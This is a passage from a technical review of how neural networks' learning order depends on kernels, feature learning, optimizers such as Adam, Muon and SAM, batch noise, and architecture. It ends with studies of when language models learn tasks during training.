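The feature ODE does not model individual neurons. Its stretches apply to the whole hidden layer, as if every neuron contributed in the same way throughout training. In an actual network, neurons can specialize, with a few responding strongly to particular directions while the rest barely change.

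How much this matters depends on the target. Turnbull and colleagues tracked how much each neuron's input varied across examples. On the target z₁, all the neurons changed together, and the predictions held throughout training. On z₁ + z₁z₂, the neurons specialized somewhat, but the predicted loss was still close to the actual loss.

The predictions failed on the sum of two pure squares, one in each of two directions with equal variance. About 500 of some 8,000 neurons became orders of magnitude more responsive than the others. The loss fell earlier than predicted, even though the first layer as a whole had changed less than predicted. Turnbull and colleagues think the specialized neurons caused the early fall. No such group formed in a comparison network whose training could only stretch or mix the inputs to all neurons together, and that network's loss followed the prediction.

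This failure involves two parts of equal strength in one network, a case the separate-network experiment does not test. Because the two squares are interchangeable, the result casts doubt on the predicted time but cannot show that the predicted order is wrong. Modular addition would be a harder case, because its learning order is the order in which specialized groups of neurons form.

### Networks that start lazy and become rich

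Some networks, like the wide linear ones described earlier, start lazy and become rich later in the same run, so a ranking from the initial kernel can become outdated. A single step of feature learning is not enough to change the order, at least in deep linear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated how predictions from kernel ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large weights, change when the first gradient step adds a feature to each layer's kernel. With the same penalty, the new kernel gives the old prediction multiplied by a constant. The parts of the prediction keep their relative sizes, so any reordering has to come from later steps or from nonlinearity. Their study does not measure learning order itself.

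In grokking, a network's loss on new data falls much later than its training loss. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to the network first fitting its training data with its initial features and only later learning better ones.

Their main example is a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. The target is the square of the input's component along one direction. Each hidden unit outputs a linear term plus a smaller quadratic term. With D-dimensional inputs, linear functions have an eigenvalue of 1/D in the initial kernel, and quadratic functions have one of order 1/D². The initial kernel therefore favours linear functions, although the target has no linear part.

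The network first fit a linear function anyway. With few examples, a linear function can match some training labels by chance, so the training loss fell while the loss on new data rose. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights began to align with the target's direction. The linear part then shrank, and the loss on new data fell.

The initial kernel correctly predicted which function the network would learn first, but the target does not contain that function. A learning order that ranks only the parts of the target would miss this stage. The stage would not occur with unlimited data, because a linear function could no longer match the labels by chance. Experiments that draw fresh examples at every step, including the polynomial one, therefore cannot reveal such stages.

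Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by multiplying the output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, and removed it with a small enough constant. Weakening the quadratic term in the hidden units also lengthened the delay, because the initial kernel then suited the target less well. The final loss on new data was lower with the weaker term, because the network had less need to learn better features when its initial ones were already useful.

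Another experiment used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as training labels. For the top eigenvector, the training and test losses fell together. For the 70th, the test loss fell late, and for the 100th, the network never generalized from the data it had. The kernel's ranking still separated easy targets from hard ones, but the initial features alone would not have been enough to generalize on the 70th eigenvector.

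Explanations of what drives the later change differ. Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and the overall size of the weights grew during training. So grokking doesn't require weight decay, but weight decay can be one cause. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. In these settings, training first approaches a solution that overfits, and a different bias later corrects it.

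Direct measurements of the kernel support the idea of a change in regime. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews two such measurements. In one, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions moved from directions unrelated to the correct answer towards predictive ones as the network began to generalize. In the other, the kernel had already changed substantially before performance on new data improved.

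More diverse initial features can also lengthen the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, trained small two-layer networks on the product of three out of ten binary inputs. They estimated how many independent functions were needed to approximate the hidden units' responses. When this number was higher, the fastest runs fitted the training data sooner. The time needed to generalize also fell at first, but rose again beyond a certain diversity. They hypothesize that the output layer then fits the examples so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer.

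*Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor, lazy initialization and recommends avoiding it by making the initial weights smaller relative to the target, instead of waiting for the features to change. When Kumar and colleagues varied the output multiplier, it had the expected effect on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. They trained the transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and acknowledge that how adaptive optimizers induce grokking is still poorly understood.

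## How the optimizer changes the order

The exact learning orders assume gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. A strong part of the target produces a large gradient, so the network learns it quickly. But developers of language models mostly use optimizers that rescale the gradient before applying it. If the rescaling evens out gradient sizes, it removes the differences that produce the predicted order.

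### How Adam and Muon rescale a gradient

Adam is the standard optimizer for transformers. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. The weight's step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has one of 0.001. The ratio is 1 in both cases, so both weights move equally far. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, positive and negative values cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the weight moves less.

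With typical settings, the first average covers about 10 steps and the second about 1,000. If both covered only the current step, Adam would become sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Theorists often analyse sign descent because Adam is harder to solve.

Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. It accumulates the matrix's recent gradients, splits the result into its singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. A gradient with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.01 becomes an update that is equally large in all three directions. An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with Muon.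 The paper's theory uses spectral descent, a simpler version that computes the decomposition exactly and doesn't accumulate past gradients.

Adam equalizes update sizes across individual weights, while Muon equalizes them across the singular directions of the update matrix. Their simplified versions, sign descent and spectral descent, follow identical equations in a diagonal linear network. In a general weight matrix, however, Adam's rescaling can mix modes that started out separate, which is why theorists have exact learning times for simplified Muon but not for Adam.

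### Adam and simple features

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on classifying points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left. The other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. A straight vertical line separates the classes well, but a bent line does slightly better.

When a two-layer ReLU network was trained with gradient descent, all its hidden neurons aligned with the horizontal axis, so its decision boundary was a straight line that didn't depend on the vertical input. With Adam, many neurons aligned with the diagonals, and the boundary bent. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, explains the difference. A neuron that counts towards the two-cluster class has some gradient in both the horizontal and vertical directions, and sign descent moves it equally far in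 each, however small the vertical gradient is.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved the contrast between gradient flow and sign descent assuming unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simplified loss. They found the same contrast in experiments with Adam, finite data and an ordinary classification loss, although the bent line raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. The theorem describes where the neurons point after unlimited training, so it covers which features the network learns but not when it learns them.

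They also tested spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one task, each class of handwritten digits came with a coloured patch, and the test images had the colours swapped. In another, the network had to tell cars from trucks, and a handwritten digit above each vehicle agreed with the label 95% of the time. In a third, the true rule was the sign of a degree-eight staircase function, and one other variable agreed with the label most of the time.

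| Measurement | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colours: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Vehicles: accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Vehicles: the same, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase: correlation with the true rule, after retraining the last layer | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Staircase: correlation with the spurious variable, after retraining the last layer | 0.78 | 0.36 |

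Whether the network trained with SGD counts as having learned to recognize vehicles depends on whether the threshold applies to its output or its features. In the worst combination of vehicle and digit, where the digit was misleading, the network almost never classified the vehicle correctly. But its hidden layers contained enough information about vehicles for a retrained output layer to reach 71% accuracy.

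The staircase comparison is the most informative about order because Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two networks at the lowest training loss that both reached. At that loss, the network trained with Adam had learned more of the complex rule than the other network had. It also carried less information about the simple variable, which equal growth of all features would not explain.

### Rare and frequent words

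Some words are thousands of times more common than others, which gives language data a natural ranking by gradient size. Kunstner and colleagues (2024) traced Adam's advantage on language data to this imbalance. In Vasudeva and colleagues' summary, SGD performs worse when rare classes make up a significant part of the data, while Adam is less affected.

A rough calculation suggests how much less a word's rarity slows learning under Adam than under SGD. The weights that represent a word at a language model's input receive a gradient only from batches that contain the word. Suppose the word appears in a fraction f of batches and produces the same gradient G each time. The average gradient is then fG, and the average squared gradient is fG². SGD moves the weights at a speed proportional to f, while Adam's speed is proportional to fG/√(fG²), which is √f. If one word is 100 times rarer than another,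 its weights move 100 times more slowly under SGD but only 10 times more slowly under Adam.

The estimate applies to words that appear at least about once every thousand steps, because Adam's running average of squared gradients covers about that many steps. With Adam, the network still learns the more frequent of these words first, but the gaps between the times it learns them are smaller.

Two later studies, both from 2026 and reviewed by Dragutinović and colleagues, extended the comparison to Muon. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* compared optimizers on images with unbalanced classes and on short stories. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* used questions about biographies that appeared with different frequencies in the training data. In both studies, networks trained with Muon learned common and rare items more evenly. This brings the learning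 times closer together but does not necessarily change which items are learned first.

### Muon can reverse the order in a linear network

In the two-layer linear network, gradient flow changes a mode's two weights, a and b, at speeds proportional to the remaining error and to each other's size. Spectral descent removes both factors. While the response ab is below its final value w, the equations are simply

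da/dt = 1, db/dt = 1.

From a start near zero, every mode's response grows as t², so a mode with target strength w stops growing at time √w. The weakest mode finishes first because its target is the smallest. The loss has no long plateaus because modes can grow without their gradients building up first.

Dragutinović and colleagues present this result as a restatement of earlier work. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) derive the same order independently in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Both derivations assume that the network's modes already line up with the target's. Rhee and colleagues found that small random weights come to line up this way early in training, and sooner when they start smaller.

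The reversal depends on measuring learning as a fraction of each mode's final strength. If the threshold is instead a fixed response size, all modes that reach it do so at the same time.

With white inputs, the final weight w equals the correlation s, so "weakest" has only one meaning. With unequal variances, w and s differ, and the equations above imply that the mode with the smallest final weight finishes first, provided that inputs and target are aligned. In the earlier example, A has a final weight of 0.5 and B has one of 3, so spectral descent would finish learning A at time 0.71 and B at 1.73. The kernel also learns A first, but because A has the larger input variance. Three exact theories thus rank the same linear features by different quantities: variance in the kernel, correlation under gradient flow from small weights, and final weight, smallest first, under spectral descent.

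Adding layers brings the modes' completion times closer together. In a chain of L matrices, each factor grows at the same constant speed and stops at w^(1/L), where w is the mode's strength. A mode 16 times as strong as another takes four times as long to complete with two layers, but only twice as long with four.

Muon does not reverse the order in every architecture. Dragutinović and colleagues also solved linear self-attention on the regression task described earlier, in which gradient flow learns high-variance input directions first. With long input sequences, the final weight for a direction is inversely proportional to its variance λ. That weight is a product of three factors, so spectral descent finishes learning a direction in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). High-variance directions still finish first, but halving the variance lengthens the learning time by only 26%, while under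 gradient flow it quadruples the initial wait. All the heads grow together from the start, so learning no longer happens in separate stages.

### Small batches can restore the order

These results describe full-batch training, in which every step uses the exact gradient. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, and the sampling noise interacts with the rescaling. If an estimate is +3 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is +1, so on average gradient descent moves the weight as it would without noise. Sign descent would also move the weight if there were no noise, but here the signs of the estimates average to zero, so on average it makes no progress. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses a thought experiment of this kind to distinguish the two optimizers.

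*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the same effect can restore the lost information about gradient size. For two modes with remaining errors of 4 and 1, zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives average signs of 0.31 and 0.08, which nearly preserves the 4-to-1 ratio. With a standard deviation of 1, the average signs are 1.00 and 0.68, and most of the difference is lost. When noise is large compared with the gradient, the average update is therefore almost proportional to the gradient.

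They insert this average into the equation for a two-layer linear network with white inputs, and assume that the noise variance is proportional to the loss. Under strong noise, a mode follows

dq/dt = √q (s − q).

The next table shows when each of two modes reaches half its final strength. The modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at q = 0.001. The rows use different units of time, so only the order and ratio of the two times can be compared across rows.

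| Training rule | Equation | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Time for weaker ÷ time for stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | dq/dt = q(s − q) | 2.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Full-batch Muon (spectral flow) | dq/dt = √q until q = s | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Muon with strong batch noise | dq/dt = √q (s − q) | 0.87 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Full-batch Muon finishes learning the weaker mode at time 1.9, when the stronger mode has reached only a quarter of its final strength. It finishes learning the stronger mode at 3.9. Noise restores the order in which the stronger mode is learned first.

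However, the noisy equation does not restore clear stages. When the stronger mode reaches 90% of its final strength, the weaker one is at 1% under gradient flow but at 54% under noisy Muon. The ratio of 2.0 is also measured in rescaled time. In training steps, the weaker mode takes only about 1.4 times as long as the stronger one, because the noise shrinks with the loss and each step late in training therefore covers more rescaled time.

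Adding layers helps separate the stages of learning, because the noisy equation approaches the one for gradient flow in a two-layer network, where the stages are well separated.

Jacobs and Burkholz trained two-layer linear networks to reproduce a matrix with five nonzero singular values. The networks learned these values one after another with gradient descent, but in parallel with full-batch Muon. When Muon used a single example per batch, the networks again learned the values one after another, with longer delays than the theory predicts. They suspect that the theory underestimates the delays because it assumes equal noise in all directions, while the noise in real batches is concentrated in a few. The contrast between large and small batches persisted when they added momentum. Changing the learning rate for small-batch Muon hardly altered the learning curves after they adjusted for step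 size.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that deep linear networks trained with ordinary SGD still learn their modes in stages, from strongest to weakest. Each mode takes longer to learn than under full-batch gradient descent, even though SGD's noise doesn't change the average gradient at any given point.

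One likely reason for the delay is that small weights grow by multiplication, so fluctuations slow their growth. If a weight alternately grows by 50% and shrinks by 30%, the average change is +10% per step, but the weight grows by only 5% every two steps, or about 2.5% per step. Corlouer and colleagues also show that the noise along a mode peaks while the network is learning that mode and fades afterward. Experimenters could use this noise to time when a mode is learned without relying on the total loss.

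Batch noise therefore preserves the order under gradient descent and can restore it under Muon. Under Muon, the order depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient, so batch size alone does not determine it. In the same network, a weak mode's gradient can be well below the noise while a strong mode's gradient is well above it.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This procedure favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

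Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, compared SAM with gradient descent in linear self-attention. Let v be the size of the weights in a head that is starting to learn an input direction with variance λ. Up to a common unit of time, the early equations are

dv/dt = λ²v² under gradient descent,

dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λ²v under SAM.

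The additional term slows the growth of every feature. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that SAM makes the early learning times more even, as long as ρ is less than about 0.87 times the initial weights. In their simulations, the drops in the loss were also more evenly spaced.

The effect proved in the theorem can be very small, and it does not reverse the order. Suppose two directions have variances of 2 and 1, the weights start at 0.01, and the early phase ends at v = 0.5λ^(−1/3). If ρ is 80% of the permitted maximum, both directions take about twice as long under SAM as under gradient descent, but the ratio between their learning times falls only from 4.02 to 4.01. The more even spacing in the simulations must come mostly from something outside this calculation, such as larger perturbations or later training.

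Gangavarapu and colleagues then tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They trained a small language model briefly, identified the examples on which its loss stayed high, and added copies of these when fine-tuning larger models on mathematics. Accuracy improved under both AdamW and Muon, by up to 18% in relative terms. Adding copies of the easy examples lowered accuracy. These experiments measured final accuracy, so they do not show whether the larger models learned the hard examples earlier.

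### Strong and weak features in nonlinear networks

The linear theory predicts that gradient descent favours the stronger feature, while Muon treats strong and weak features more equally. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this in a convolutional network, using Muon itself with ordinary batches. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. To see which feature the network relied on, they tested it on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown.

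The network relied on the digit for much longer with SGD than with Muon before the pixel began to influence its answers. With Muon, the pixel dominated by the end. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features throughout training, so the optimizers differed in how much weight the output gave to each feature.

SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images that contained only the digit when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright. The same crossover appeared when the pixel was present in only 90% or 95% of training images. Adam also did worse than SGD in the basic version of the task, which contrasts with the results of Vasudeva and colleagues.

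The two sets of results are compatible if the optimizer's effect depends on the strength of the spurious feature. A coloured patch or a clear handwritten digit is easy to learn, so gradient descent learns it first, which may leave little error to drive the learning of other features. Gradient descent learns a weak feature, such as a dim pixel, late, and rescaling the gradients makes the network learn it earlier. An optimizer can therefore make a network more or less likely to learn a spurious feature, depending on how early gradient descent would learn it.

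The order also matters when one internal solution can serve several tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven output channels, connected through one hidden matrix. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-channel combinations.

With SGD, the network also gave correct outputs for the 35 combinations it had never seen, and its hidden matrix had an approximate rank of four, the minimum the task requires. With spectral descent, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on many of the unseen ones. A hidden direction used by many combinations receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than a direction used by only one. Spectral descent removes this advantage, so the network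 can memorize the combinations separately before a shared solution becomes dominant.

### Evidence from transformers

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. They trained it to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. The training sequences used jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used a jump of −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the new jump almost as well as the familiar jump of 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW predicted the new jump poorly.

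SGD lost this advantage when cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, replaced the squared loss. Adding layer normalization, which rescales activations, also removed the advantage, as did adding the feed-forward layers that practical transformers contain or using smaller attention heads. The experiment shows that the optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect that SGD would help a standard language model find one.

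They also manipulated the order directly. Presenting the jumps in stages did not help Muon. AdamW did much better on the unseen jump when it trained the attention heads one after another, with the weights within each head gradually unlocked, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. This suggests that the order in which parts of a network start learning can affect the final solution even when the data stay the same.

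Jacobs and Burkholz examined larger transformers trained with Muon, but they measured the effective rank of the weights instead of the learning order. Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix substantially uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. A matrix with exactly four nonzero singular values, all equal, has an effective rank of 4, and one with a single dominant value has an effective rank close to 1. If small batches restore strongest-first learning, networks trained with them might end up using fewer directions.

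In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks. The effective rank of the matrix that compares positions in attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest, which was 24 times as large.

The effect was much smaller in a language model than in the linear experiment, where learning changed from parallel to sequential. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a Llama model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, using batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. From the smallest batch size to the largest, the total effective rank of the model's layers rose from about 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the increase was 0.3%. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

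The number of steps also complicates the comparison. Every run used the same number of tokens, so the run with the largest batches took about 6,100 steps and the one with the smallest took about 24,400. Random initial matrices have a high effective rank, and larger batches leave fewer steps in which to lower it. Raising the learning rate, which partly compensates for having fewer steps, halved the effect.

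Even a large difference in final rank would be only indirect evidence about learning order. A network can learn several directions at once and still finish with a low rank, as the linear networks with low-rank initial weights did. It can also learn directions strictly in sequence and finish with a high rank because the task needs many of them. To test whether small batches restore the order in language models, an experiment would have to track separate skills during training and compare when they are learned across batch sizes, accounting for the number of steps.

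## Transformers and the training records of language models

A language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) in text. Language models are harder to study than the networks in the previous experiments because nobody can list the separate parts of their target. Some researchers train small transformers on data whose structure they can calculate or control. Others take large models whose developers saved copies of the weights (checkpoints) at intervals during training, and run the same tests on every checkpoint.

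### Clones of natural text

Some patterns in text involve only two tokens, such as an adjective and the noun it usually describes. Others appear only when one looks at three or more tokens together, just as the product z₁z₂z₃ is uncorrelated with each of its variables. The number of tokens involved is the order of the interaction. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks learn increasingly complex approximations to the distribution of their training data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) asked in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* whether transformers likewise learn low-order interactions in text before high-order ones.

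Belrose and colleagues showed that during training the Pythia models, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints, first match the frequencies of single tokens and then those of pairs. Extending the analysis to longer sequences is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples.

Rende and colleagues instead made clones of the text, artificial datasets that keep only the interactions up to a chosen order. They first trained a restricted transformer to fill in masked tokens. Its attention depends only on token positions, and it squares its activations between layers. A single layer can relate the masked token to only one other token at a time, and each further layer doubles the number of context tokens the model can combine. A model with n layers therefore captures interactions up to order 2^(n−1) + 1, which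 is 3, 9 and 33 for two, four and six layers.

They then used each restricted model to rewrite 620 real sequences into clones, replacing tokens one at a time over 20 passes. They trained an ordinary transformer on the original text and measured its loss on each clone throughout training. Once the transformer has learned the interactions in a clone, its loss on that clone should stop falling.

The first test used a four-layer transformer and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The losses on all the clones fell together until about step 6,000. The loss on the third-order clone changed little after step 10,000, the loss on the ninth-order clone levelled off at about step 30,000, and the loss on the 33rd-order clone was still falling at step 100,000. The same pattern appeared on a second collection of text and in a two-layer model trained to predict the next token, whose loss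 on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps. The four-layer model was trained with SGD and the two-layer model with AdamW, so the pattern doesn't depend on which of the two optimizers is used. The next-token model had a clear learning order even though its loss fell in one smooth drop, without visible stages.

Rende and colleagues did find stages when they controlled the data, training a three-layer version of the restricted transformer on generated sequences whose tokens interacted in groups of four. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible with second-order interactions, then at the lowest possible with third-order interactions. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. They used a simplified two-layer version to show why the earlier layer learns later. Its output is squared, and the square function is flat at zero, so weights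 that start at zero receive no gradient. These weights begin to grow only if they are slightly disturbed and the data contain suitable three-token correlations. The analysis does not estimate how long this takes.

The clones are good evidence that the order of an interaction in natural text affects how long a model takes to learn it. They can't show which theory is right, because fixed kernels and feature-learning networks can both learn low-degree terms first. Distinguishing the theories would require comparing interactions of the same order that differ in leap (the number of new variables each adds).

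The measurement could also hide continued progress on low-order patterns, because as a transformer learns high-order patterns, its predictions may get worse on a clone that lacks them. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling may leave traces of the original text in the clones.

### A small transformer and the linear theory

*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience* (Jones and McClelland, 2025) compares a transformer with the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues. The training set had 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", built from eight animals and plants, four relations and 36 completions. The transformer had one layer and one attention head, and learned to predict the last word of each sentence through full-batch gradient descent.

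The modes of such a small dataset are easy to calculate. The strongest one represents the overall frequency of each completion. The second separates plants from animals, the third mostly separates birds from fish, the fourth trees from flowers, and the sixth the oak from the pine. The network learned the overall frequencies first and then the other modes from strongest to weakest. Stronger modes also rose more steeply, as they do in a linear network.

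The first mode had two other advantages. The untrained network's output already overlapped with it, and information about the relation ("can" or "has") reaches the output through only two weight matrices, while information about the animal or plant passes through four.

The learning order also produced a temporary error about the pine, the only plant in the dataset without leaves. The network's estimate that a pine has leaves first rose because the network had learned what plants have in common, then fell as it began to learn the mode that separates the pine from the oak. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint would have mistaken this for a lasting error.

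The results agree closely with the theory, but the task requires little of what a transformer can do. Attention stayed evenly divided between the two input words throughout training, and the feed-forward layer contributed almost nothing. A reduced model with fixed attention and no feed-forward layer reproduced the loss curves. This reduced model is a chain of weight matrices with normalization steps and a final softmax, which is close to a deep linear network. Jones and McClelland also compared only the order and shape of the curves with the theory, so the result provides little evidence about exact learning times.

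### The first steps of training

Real text has too many modes for this treatment, but the start of training is simpler to analyze. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for a transformer's weights in the first steps of training, using only statistics of the training text. Their transformer has several attention layers but no feed-forward layers. It is trained by full-batch gradient descent, starting from weights at or near zero.

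The formulas use three matrices of token statistics. B records how often one token directly follows another. Φ records how often one token appears anywhere before another in the same context. Q combines B and Φ to measure how much attending to one token helps predict what follows another. The elapsed time is t = sη, where s is the number of steps and η is the learning rate. The table shows the approximate growth of each kind of weight over many small steps, and the exact coefficient in the formulas after five steps with η = 0.005.

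| Weights | Proportional to | Growth | Coefficient after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: which tokens to predict | B | t | 0.025 |
| Value: what an attended token contributes | Φ and B multiplied | t²/2 | 0.00025 |
| Attention: which tokens to attend to | Q | t⁴/8 | 0.00000002 |

The powers of t come from how the layers depend on one another. The output weights receive a gradient immediately and grow in proportion to t. The value weights affect the predictions only through the output weights, so their gradient is proportional to t and they grow as t²/2. The attention weights act through both the output and value weights, so their gradient grows as t · t²/2 and they grow as t⁴/8. The network therefore learns first which tokens follow which, then how to use the wider context, and finally where to attend.

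The first formula also predicts the order in which the model learns individual associations. The output weight for a pair of tokens grows at a rate roughly proportional to how often the pair occurs. If one pair is 100 times as common as another, its weight reaches a given small size in about a hundredth of the time.

This is a learning order derived from a corpus, but the theorem covers a very short period. With three layers and sequences of 200 tokens, it requires t to stay below about 0.028, which is five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. In a test on TinyStories at this learning rate, the formulas matched the weights for much longer, with a cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights above 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. At ten times the learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity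 ignores the overall size of a matrix, so these tests support the predicted features more than the predicted times.

Im and colleagues also compared their statistics with the first 512 training steps of Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers. Almost every layer matched strongly in the early steps. The model then diverged from these simple associations, starting with its earlier layers.

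### Parities with two architectures

Corpus statistics leave out the effect of the architecture, which can be large. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and fully connected networks on the same parity tasks. Each input has d bits, about half of which matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among these is odd or even. The task gets harder as d grows.

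With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, the fully connected network and the transformer both reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected network reached 22 bits, while the transformer got worse. At 18 bits, the transformer correctly classified only 50.6% of its training examples, which is little better than guessing. When every batch contained new examples, it failed on parities of more than 10 bits.

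With a fixed number of steps, a model trains on each example fewer times when the dataset is larger, so Paren repeated the experiment with steps proportional to the number of examples. More data then helped the transformer learn larger parities, but it still slowed training on the hardest ones. At 22 bits, the transformer fitted 90.4% of 24,000 examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, even with ten times as many steps. This matters for language models because developers usually train them on each piece of text only once.

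Transformers performed better than fully connected networks with wrong labels, but worse with large parities. In one dataset, five easy features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one harder feature always agreed with it. Fresh examples made the fully connected networks more accurate but often made the transformers less accurate. When the harder feature was complex enough, the transformers did not learn it at all.

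A ranking calculated from the data alone would be the same for both architectures, so it could not explain this difference. But architecture isn't the only possible cause, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the other networks, and they used a different learning rate and stronger regularization. Paren also measured accuracy at the end of training, so the results show which features a network learned within a given number of steps, not the order in which it learned them.

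### Emergence times in ten language models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the order in which language models learn a set of tasks. It tested checkpoints of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The 91 tasks were short questions with a single correct answer. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of a country. The other 38 were composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which the model exceeded 80% accuracy.

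The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Liu and colleagues compared each of the 45 pairs of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to change the form of a word, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multistep arithmetic and the harder composite tasks late or not at all.

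Models of similar size were often more strongly correlated than models of the same family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components, as in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both. All three involved finding the first letter of a text. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in only a third of cases, or about 25 of the 76.

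This looks like a staircase, in which learning one part helps the network learn the next, but the scoring could produce the same result. A composite answer is correct only if every operation in it is correct. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the composite right only 72% of the time. It then passes the 80% threshold on both components but not on the composite, even if learning the components did not help it learn the composite. A composite that a model never learns also fits the expected order automatically, and composites that involve spelling a word backwards mostly stayed at zero accuracy throughout training.

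### How the measurements affect the agreement

The agreement between models depends heavily on the threshold used to define emergence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 pairs of models with several definitions, including relative thresholds, which are fractions of a model's own best score on the task.

| Threshold | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
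| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They argue that a relative threshold is misleading for weak models. If a model's best score on a task is 10%, it reaches half of this at 5%, when it can't really do the task. They think a fixed threshold marks when the underlying computation starts to work.

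This is reasonable, but a fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it mixes how fast a model learns with the level it finally reaches. Most of the exact theories define learning time as the time a part takes to reach some fraction of its final strength, which is closer to the relative threshold. With the relative threshold, the agreement is much weaker and almost disappears for some pairs of models.

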